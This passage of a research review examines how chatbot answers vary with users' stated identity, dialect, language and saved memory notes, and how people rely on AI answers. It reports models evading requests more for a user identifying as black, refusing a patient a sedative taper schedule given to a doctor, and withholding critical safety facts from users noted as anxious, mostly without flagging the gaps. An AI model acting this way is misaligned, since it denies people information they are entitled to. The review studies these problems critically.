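The setup was also very artificial, since hardly anyone describes their village and schooling before asking a multiple-choice question. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that such models produce caricatures. These caricatures may have exaggerated the results. One of Claude's replies included a stage direction about speaking in broken English, which suggests that Claude treated the biography partly as a script.

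Later experiments have not found a uniform penalty for less educated users. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well models predict drug side effects and found that ChatGPT-4o did worse for highly educated users. A smaller medical model was also less accurate for people with postgraduate degrees and more accurate for people with little education.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether stating an identity has the same effect as sounding like a member of that group. They used Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, two open-weight models that anyone can download, and asked each model to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests came from a sales executive who said he was black, white or Singaporean. Others had no biography and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish,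 the colloquial English of Singapore.

Qwen never refused, while Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the man who said he was black than for the one who said he was white. Nearly all of these 1,743 failures were evasions, such as a request to see the full prompt, and 38 were outright refusals.

Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that Gemma evaded the request less often for dialect users mostly because their prompts left out the biography. It evaded about 28% of the time for the user who said he was black, 5% of the time for African American English, and 4% of the time for standard English with no biography. Only Singlish, at under 1%, did noticeably better than plain standard English. Haq and Saldías instead conclude that dialect bypasses safety training that a stated identity triggers.

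User biographies in prompts have become less artificial since 2024, because many chatbots now keep notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five models 100 everyday questions whose answers had to include certain critical facts. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and the answer must warn about carbon monoxide. The table gives the percentage of answers that left out at least one critical fact.

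| Model | No note about the user's traits or preferences | Note: prefers short, simple answers | Model's own notes after the user mentioned anxiety and trouble with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% |

A single saved preference for short answers made every model leave out more information. In 78% to 96% of these cases, nothing in the answer indicated that anything was missing. Most of the loss occurred because the answers were shorter. Across the models, notes about the user raised the share of answers with a critical omission by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of equal length. Short answers can still be safe. In 23 words, Gemini warned a generator owner to keep the generator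 well away from the house.

The last column is more relevant to skill because the user never asked for less information. They only mentioned, in an unrelated chat, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms, and the models usually made a note of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any earlier chat seems to make answers somewhat less complete. Compared with the same chat without the remark, omissions clearly increased only for DeepSeek, by 8 points. A cleaner comparison gave the models either notes describing an anxious user who was bad with numbers or irrelevant notes of the same length. Three of the five models left out more with the notes about the user, by 7 to 12 points. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it deliberately withheld specific information because of the user in 61% to 78% of cases with such a note, compared with 1% without one.

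Cahyono did not show that the omissions hurt anyone. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, about a fifth of the plans were harmful or uninformed, almost regardless of the notes. But a capable model can fill in a missing warning from its own knowledge, which a person who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning can't do.

Doctors and patients also get different answers. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) has 22 medical cases, each in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one case, a patient has a ten-day supply of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly, and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five trials, but gave a psychiatrist one in all five. Across the five models Gringras could compare, answers to patients averaged 0.38 points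 worse on a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omission. The difference was 0.22 with a second AI judge, which two physicians checked.

The gap may partly reflect reasonable caution. A psychiatrist can watch for seizures, and Claude did warn the patient against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. Gringras also chose cases where safety training was likely to get in the way. The two versions differed in wording, purpose and some clinical details, so the gap reflects the whole framing. Still, a patient who knows the medical vocabulary could probably get some of the doctor's answer by writing like a doctor, and people differ greatly in their ability to do that.

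### How the user writes

Many people write to chatbots in a second language, or in a first language they never learned to write with ease. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how much this matters using FABLE, a dataset built from 173,726 real chatbot requests in English and Chinese, all for writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories. A language model translated the Chinese requests into English at skill levels from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Versions of one request ranged from a level 1 translation that began "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" to fluent English at level 4.

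This produced 190,911 versions. The researchers tested 34 open-weight models on a sample of 5,000 and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. They gave the grader a good translation of each request so that it would judge the answer by what the user had wanted.

The models did not copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a separate test on three models, poorly organised requests with a narrow vocabulary tended to receive answers with the same weaknesses. This is a problem for people who use a chatbot because they struggle to write.

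The overall quality of the answer depended on slightly different features of the user's writing. Each step up in content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics went with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points, and content and mechanics mattered most. Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of this calculation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. So users who spell badly do seem to get worse answers, even though those answers are spelled correctly.

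Each step is small, but if the effects simply add together, going from the bottom level to the top on all four would improve an answer by 0.8 to 1.4 points out of 5. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Few people write at the bottom level on all four, though. For someone one level below a fluent writer on each, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

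The effect of content is the least surprising and perhaps has the least to do with language. The instructions for low content called for vague and underdeveloped ideas, and a vague request would get a worse answer from a human assistant too. Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing pairs of requests with similar meanings. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse answers. Odd results like these are common when measures of writing overlap, so the total effect is more believable than the separate figures.

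The experiment also covers only writing tasks, Chinese speakers, and first replies, though a real user might go on to correct a misunderstanding. A model produced the imperfect English by imitating learners. The grader's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human raters. None of the 34 models tested was larger than about 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may perform better.

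The wording of a medical question still affects how newer and larger models answer it. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 60 low-risk medical questions into 4,320 prompts, in English and Chinese, formal and colloquial, with either precise medical terms or the looser wording of someone with low health literacy. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All five answered every question, but their answers to the looser wording consistently had less key information and fewer concrete next steps.

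The answers were incomplete, but two medically trained reviewers checked 230 of them and found no factual errors. An omission can do as much harm as an error, and it is harder to catch because checking each sentence does not reveal what is missing. However, Xu and colleagues scored all versions of a question against the same checklist, and some people who ask a plain question may want only a plain answer, without the biological mechanism that the checklist required.

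Dialect has a smaller effect on simple factual questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used software to rewrite questions in six varieties of English and compared the accuracy of three models. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the three, on three question sets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ and MMLU (academic and professional subjects).

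| Variety of English | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% |
| African American | 85.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% |
| Indian | 85.4% | 96.5% | 68.8% |
| Singaporean | 84.6% | 96.1% | 68.7% |

The losses are at most about 3 points, but they look worse as ratios of error rates. On SciQ, the model got 1.7 times as many questions wrong in Singaporean English (3.9%) as in standard English (2.3%).

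Pan and colleagues also report losses of around 20%, but these come from counting only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. On MMLU, for example, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, yet it lost 21.6 points by this stricter count. Many of its answers were guesses, so any rewording would have made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and this method counts only the first kind of change.

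Three grammatical features of African American English each accounted for at least 45% of the loss in answer quality on the questions they affected: "y'all", the missing verb in "she always studying", and "it" where standard English has "there". Software generated the dialect text, and the models were small or are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. They may also be too low, since Pan and colleagues cite work in which African American English written by people caused larger losses than the software's version.

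### Why matching levels of schooling do not show worse answers

In places where people write more complex prompts to Claude, its replies also tend to be more complex, which seems at first to confirm that better writers get better answers. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts and Claude's replies. The averages for prompts and replies correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

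Appel and colleagues take this as a sign that how people prompt determines how effective Claude can be. But the correlation is with how difficult a reply is to read, not how good it is, so it does not establish that. Someone who asks a simple question and gets a simple, correct reply has what they needed, and a reply at university level might serve them worse.

Subject matter could explain much of the match between the schooling needed to understand requests and replies, even if Claude treats everyone the same. Requests about software and the replies to them both took 13.8 years of schooling to understand, while requests about managing everyday life took 9.1 years and the replies 9.4. A country where more people use Claude for programming will therefore have higher averages for both. Country averages also hide variation between individuals, so the correlation could be much weaker across individual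 conversations.

If anything, the report's success figures suggest the opposite. By Claude's estimate, it succeeded at 70% of tasks that required less than a high-school education and 66% of those at college level. That does not mean less educated people get better service, since college-level tasks are harder no matter who asks. A fair test would give Claude the same task in simple and sophisticated wording and check whether the results were equally correct, which is closer to what the experiments with altered prompts do.

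### Which language the user writes in

Differences between languages can be much larger than those between dialects. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) asked five open-weight models 1,000 questions in each of four languages and supplied the Wikipedia article each question was about. A separate program flagged any part of an answer that the article did not support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one flagged part.

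| Model | Parameters | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Larger models narrow the gap in percentage points but do not close it. The gap between English and Icelandic falls from 53 points with the smallest model to 16 with the largest. An Icelandic speaker using the largest model still gets more flagged answers than an English speaker using the smallest, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters.

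Some of the gap may come from the measurement. Thoresen and Smart warn that their program may raise more false alarms in languages with less training data. Models also break Icelandic text into more pieces than English, which gives the program more chances to flag something. The models were given the article, so the results show little about how often they get facts wrong from memory.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested factual recall in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, the largest model correctly named Mertzon in English and German but gave wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Accuracy across all the factual questions also fell sharply in these three languages. Roughly a tenth of the translated questions contained errors, and the automatic marking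 was less reliable outside English, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the measured one.

The example shows that a model can learn a fact in one language and still fail to produce it in another. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the likely reasons. Training rewards a model mainly for predicting common text, so it learns little from rare languages and often falls back on an answer that only sounds plausible. Models process text in fragments, and the usual methods keep common English words whole but cut words from other languages into many pieces. Models also do worse when people type Indian languages in the Latin alphabet, as many do on their phones, even when the models appear to understand the text.

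Xu and colleagues found that some models gave less complete medical answers in Chinese than in English, while others did not. The disadvantage therefore falls mainly on languages with little text online rather than on all languages other than English.

### What users could fix, and what only developers can

Learning to use AI well could help most with vague requests. Anyone can learn to state the purpose of a letter or add relevant details, and the FABLE results suggest that this helps. Spelling and fluency in a second language take years to acquire and belong to ordinary literacy rather than AI literacy. People with weak English can sometimes avoid the problem by writing in their first language. That seems sensible for a Chinese speaker, although Zhou and colleagues did not compare answers to imperfect English with answers to the original Chinese. An Icelandic speaker with good English would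 probably get better answers in English. The option of writing in English depends on schooling, and in the Italian survey graduates were more likely than non-graduates to write to chatbots in English.

Users who know about omissions can also guard against them by deleting a saved note or asking what a short answer left out. But the experiments suggest that developers can do more, and for all users at once. Cahyono tested two remedies on the hardest case, an anxious user who preferred short answers and asked the model to keep it simple. Without either remedy, Gemini left out a critical fact in 68% of its answers. A standing instruction never to omit anything decisive, and to admit when details were missing, reduced this only to 58%, though it made nearly all the gaps visible. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the notes about the user reduced it to 44%. For DeepSeek,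 the figures in the same order were 47%, 31% and 19%.

The choice of model mattered more than either remedy. GPT-6 Luna left out critical facts less often with a note that the user preferred short answers (12%) than Gemini did without one (16%). A well-informed user might know which model to pick, but most people use whatever is free or already on their phone.

Users who write in a dialect or a smaller language can do very little to get better answers. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a substantial gap in answer quality remained even when the model was asked to translate the question into standard English first. They suggest that developers train models on questions rewritten with the few grammatical features that cause most of the trouble, several of which occur in more than one dialect.

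Developers could at least warn people when an answer in a language with little training text may be wrong. Datta and colleagues tested programs that estimate whether a model's answer is wrong, some of them by examining the model's internal activity. In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the accuracy of these programs often fell several times less than that of the models themselves, provided the programs had training examples in the language. Such a program could therefore often flag a doubtful answer in Bengali even when the chatbot could not give a better one. Users see only a fluent reply unless the developer chooses to show them the warning.

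## Who notices when an answer is wrong

Researchers measure two ways people misjudge AI answers. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right answers they reject. If nobody else is there to catch a mistake, over-reliance equals 1 − c in the expected-loss formula.

In an invented example, four people each get the same 100 answers from a chatbot, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

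| Person | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Trusts nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% |
| Checks selectively | 72 | 5 | 10% | 25% |

The first two people each have a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on the other. The third accepts a sensible number of answers but cannot tell which ones to accept. Only the fourth can somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones, accepting 90% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. A low rate of over-reliance therefore means little unless we also know how often the person accepts right answers, because general distrust also produces a low rate.

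Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in an answer matches the chance that it is right. Koch (2026) explains in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that perfectly calibrated people are right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. Someone who feels 95% sure of each answer is overconfident by 15 points. Lowering that confidence to 80% would make the person well calibrated but wouldn't show them which 20 answers are wrong. Better calibration can make people more cautious in general without helping them find a particular mistake.

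### Lower literacy and greater willingness to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it or have it used. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior managers at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more AI-literate.

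The studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests instead of self-ratings. One test had 25 questions on topics such as where algorithms are used, how they work and what the law requires. For the other, Claude and ChatGPT drafted 17 questions, one for each competence in Long and Magerko's 2020 account of AI literacy. The table covers the five studies that tested individuals and found the same pattern overall. The last column, calculated from the published statistics, gives the share of the variation in receptivity that test scores account for.

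| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 US adults, a representative sample | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
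| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |

The link runs in the same direction across the studies, but it is modest. Two students whose scores differed by ten questions would typically differ by half a point on the five-point scale. A sixth study compared 27 countries and also found more enthusiasm where there was less AI expertise. This evidence is weaker because the study measured expertise by things like AI job titles and online courses, and did not test the people whose attitudes it compared.

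Tully and colleagues explain the link by a sense of magic. People with low scores agreed more with statements likening AI to wizardry, and they felt more awe at it. Someone who knows that software can predict whether a joke is funny by matching patterns need not imagine that it has a sense of humour. Yet low scorers rated AI as less capable than high scorers did, and feared it more.

If this explanation is right, the link should be weaker for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities. Across the 26 tasks, it was weaker for those that people considered objective. In the seventh study, 1,006 members of a consumer panel each rated one of two sets of tasks from the same ten fields. In news, for example, one set included writing an opinionated editorial and the other included checking facts and sources. For tasks like the editorial, each extra correct answer on the literacy test was associated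 with a 0.12-point lower preference for AI. For tasks like fact-checking, the link reversed, and each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.08-point higher preference.

This makes the finding less alarming, because low scorers were especially keen on AI for tasks that often have no factual answer to get wrong, and a bad love poem does little harm. None of the seven studies tested whether participants would accept a wrong answer, so they measured receptivity to AI, not over-reliance on it. The student study came closest, because the highest point on its scale was handing in the chatbot's text unchanged, and the next highest included a fact check. Tully and colleagues also did not try to change anyone's AI literacy, so their results cannot show that learning about AI would make people less keen to use it.

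The results seem to conflict with surveys in the United States and Europe, which find that richer or more educated people use AI more. Part of the explanation is that willingness to use AI differs from actual use. An office worker who finds AI unremarkable may still use Copilot every day because their job involves a lot of writing, while someone who finds it marvellous may have few occasions to use it or may not know how.

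That cannot be the whole answer, because the 401 online workers reported their actual use, and those with low AI literacy scores had used AI more. But AI literacy is not the same as social advantage, and in this group it was unrelated to income. All the participants earned money by doing tasks online, so the survey missed people who don't use AI because they lack basic computer skills. The measure of use averaged five kinds of tool, including image generators and meditation apps, so a person who used ChatGPT every week and nothing else would score 1.8 out of 5, about the average. Because the average was so low, people who clicked at random would have looked like heavy users who knew little about AI. Attention checks usually remove some of these people, but rarely all of them.

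### Expecting mistakes and checking for them

Most Americans know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of those surveyed, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, 18% thought it rarely did, and 2% thought it never did. Users and non-users gave similar answers. People who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of expecting frequent mistakes compared with people who did not know it, but they also had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its output. These views are compatible because a tool can be right most of the time and still make frequent mistakes.

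Age, sex, ethnicity, region and income together explained less than 4% of the variation in people's trust in AI and in the mistakes they expected from it. This is evidence against the view that older and poorer people trust chatbots uncritically while everyone else is wary.

A small share of explained variation does not rule out moderate differences between groups. If 79% of one half of the population expected mistakes, compared with 61% of the other half, that gap of 18 percentage points would account for slightly less than 4% of the variation, because people within each half would still differ so much. The demographic details that Kelley and colleagues list do not include education, and the respondents came from online panels, which leave out people who are rarely online.

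Respondents were asked an open question about whether they checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never. Some of this group used AI only for fun, some trusted it, and some said checking would defeat the purpose of a time-saving tool. About a quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing AI results with another source. Others just read the results through to see whether anything looked odd.

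People can truthfully say that they check AI answers and still accept most of the wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates four steps: a person must suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it, find the error, and then change course. If someone checks half of the wrong answers they get, finds the error in 60% of those, and drops the answer in 90% of the cases where they find one, they reject only 27% of the wrong answers (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9).

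The first step, noticing that an answer may be wrong, is a particular weakness. In the survey, 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted something they knew. This catches ridiculous mistakes but misses plausible ones, and people can spot a contradiction only if they already know something about the subject. A general awareness that AI makes mistakes does not make up for missing knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

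### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an answer but cannot check it can still decline to rely on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Some participants could see an AI answer. The researchers chose the questions and a fairly weak model so that this answer was almost always wrong.

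The table shows one of the experiments, with 843 participants. In the rows marked "with stakes", a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, with stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, with stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

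With AI available, people almost stopped admitting that they did not know, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled. The share of right answers fell from 28% to 11%, so some people must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

In another of the experiments, people's confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely when they had AI. People without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, while those with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right.

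When offered even the small payment, people asked for AI advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. They could evidently be more careful when they had a reason. In the last experiment, the AI answer appeared without anyone asking for it, much like the summaries above search results. Without stakes, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

These experiments measure over-reliance well but barely measure under-reliance, because the AI gave hardly any right answers for people to reject. Outside the laboratory, a person who always took the AI's answer on a film question would often be right, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models could answer several of the six questions. Taking the AI's answer is harmful only when that answer is wrong, but participants had no easy way to tell that it was. The researchers did not measure AI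 literacy, so it is unknown whether people who understood AI better would have relied on it less.

### Tutors and lay people

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. Both groups took a short lesson on effective praise, which is specific and credits effort instead of talent. They then judged whether a tutor's praise of a student met that standard. The researchers made the AI's verdict correct on 16 of every 20 items.

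| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Over-reliance | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Under-reliance | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Tutors followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but also rejected more of its right ones. Because most verdicts were right, they lost more correct answers than they gained. Lay people scored higher overall, although the difference in this condition could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the AI also highlighted the words its verdict was based on.

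The over-reliance figures overstate the AI's influence, because people misjudge some items even without it. On the items the AI got wrong, tutors working without it erred 51.6% of the time and lay people 53.6%. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict therefore raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people.

Tutors were hardly better than lay people at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They accepted 79.4% of the right verdicts and 66.0% of the wrong ones, a difference of 13 points, compared with 11 points for lay people. The groups differed mainly in that tutors accepted a smaller share of both right and wrong verdicts.

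Over 20 items, tutors accepted about 0.4 fewer wrong verdicts than lay people but rejected about 1.2 more right ones. Their caution would still be the better policy if accepting a wrong verdict did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That seems unlikely for praise, but it could easily be true for a dose of medicine.

The experiment is a poor test of expertise, though. Without AI, the tutors did no better than lay people, so whatever they knew about teaching gave them no advantage on this task. They may have been more confident in their judgement without having better grounds for it. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the lay people.

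Written explanations of the verdicts made people reject fewer right ones but accept more wrong ones, and accuracy did not clearly improve. In *Explaining Too Much?*, a later experiment with 559 people, summaries of a model's reasoning also raised trust without improving performance on logic problems. A fluent explanation seems to make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right.

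### Are AI-literate people more overconfident?

A widely reported study, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), seems to show that AI literacy makes people worse judges of their own work. In the study, 246 people in the United States attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved 12.98 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier and much larger group that had worked without AI averaged 9.45.

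They probably misjudged ChatGPT more than themselves. On average, they thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it solved about 13.7. Aalto University's statement about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, adds that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per problem. People who mostly copy answers from a system they overrate will also overrate their own scores.

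Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire with three parts. The table shows how each part correlated with three outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Self-rated literacy | Overestimating one's score | Average confidence | Telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
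| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Only technical understanding was clearly linked to overestimation, and it accounted for about 4% of the variation. In the university's statement, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". The data do not support this causal claim. People who think well of themselves will tend to rate themselves highly on both AI knowledge and logic problems, which could produce a correlation of this size even if AI literacy had no effect. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire after the test, when they already believed they had done well with ChatGPT.

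The last column, which compares people's confidence in their right and wrong answers, matters more for exposure to errors. None of the three kinds of self-rated literacy was reliably related to this difference in confidence. On average, people were only slightly more confident in their right answers (82 out of 100) than in their wrong ones (77). *Teaching Students to Question the Machine (2026)* similarly reports that students' self-ratings predicted neither how they handled a chatbot during a science task nor how well they did in the end.

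When Fernandes and colleagues analysed the results with a statistical model, the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overrate themselves most, disappeared among people using AI. Some commentators took the findings to mean that AI worsens the effect, and the raw figures do look like that. The lowest-scoring 110 people overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems, and the top 22 by only 1.7. But if everyone guesses about 16 or 17 regardless of how they did, low scorers will automatically be further off, and the model allowed for this.

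Koch argues that AI separates abilities that used to go together, so a person can produce good work without understanding it or knowing how good it is. This is a plausible reading of a small literature, not a tested theory. His review is most useful for showing that confidence in oneself and confidence in AI can have opposite effects. In one experiment he describes, with 249 people, those who overrated their own competence tended to reject good AI advice. In a survey of 319 office and professional workers, those who were more confident in their own abilities reported evaluating AI output more actively, while those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. Overconfidence in oneself can thus lead people to rely on AI too little, and overconfidence in AI can lead them to rely on it too much, so a study that measures only "confidence" will mix the two effects.

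### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

AI literacy and knowledge of the subject help people catch different errors. Someone who knows to look up references can discover that a book does not exist, even if they know nothing about its field. But if the book is real and the chatbot has misdescribed its argument, finding the title in a library catalogue will reassure them. Noticing that mistake takes some knowledge of the subject, or the time to read the book.

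Subject knowledge is probably a better predictor of who catches errors than general AI literacy, because it helps people judge whether a particular answer is true, rather than mostly making them aware that some answers will be false. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people without expertise were more likely to over-rely on AI because they were less able to judge whether it was right. Similarly, some of the survey respondents said they did not bother to look up answers on subjects they knew well, because they trusted themselves to spot a mistake.

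There is little direct evidence on whether knowing about AI or knowing the subject helps people notice wrong answers. The tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts, mainly because they accepted fewer verdicts overall. Self-rated AI literacy did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Tully and colleagues tested people's AI literacy instead of asking them to rate it, but gave them no wrong answers to catch. None of these studies tested the same people on both AI and the subject and then measured which errors they caught.

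More specific knowledge of AI may help people notice more errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with three kinds of task in which people caught more errors after learning where a particular system tended to fail. A person who knows that a model often gets dates wrong can check the dates and leave the rest. But such knowledge is hard to keep current, because a new version of the model may fail somewhere else.

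The least skilled people hardly appear in this research. About two-thirds of the participants in the logic experiment had at least a bachelor's degree. For *AI-Enabled Digital Literacy Support*, Kim, Sim and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had sought help with digital skills from libraries and similar services, and found that they trusted AI too much. But 17 of the 22 had at least a bachelor's degree and all had jobs, so even this group was very different from the older, less educated people who score lowest on tests of AI knowledge.

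People also tend to consult chatbots about things they do not know, where they are least able to notice errors. A lawyer who would spot a false statement about contracts might miss one about a rash.

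## Why people do worse than the medical chatbot they consult

A chatbot can be able to answer a medical question correctly and still leave the person asking no better off. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in autumn 2024 in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

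Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They agreed on the best course of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose one of the five actions, and named the conditions that led them to choose it.

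The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

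| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's figures are estimates from other published results. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so at most 48% of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, which was 43% of the time overall.

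Bean and colleagues' summary for the public, that people are "better off not using chatbots", is fair for naming the condition. But the chatbots made no clear difference when people decided what to do, which matters more to a patient. Most people, with or without a chatbot, chose the wrong action, and they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

The models alone also did much worse at choosing an action than at naming a condition. Llama 3 chose the right action less than half the time, and its lead over its users could be due to chance. Some of the large gap between models and users in naming conditions may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Chatbot users named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to be right.

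### Where the conversations went wrong

One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, but did not mention where the pain was or how often it came. According to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article that The Star reprinted, the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had the missing details in writing but didn't know they mattered.

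*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a longer conversation from the same trial, which shows how a user may respond to such a suggestion. The user first mentioned a pain in the tummy. The chatbot sympathised and asked about food and stress, and the user added that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. The chatbot put it down to eating too much or too quickly, perhaps with indigestion or bloating, and suggested smaller meals or a walk. The user agreed to try that.

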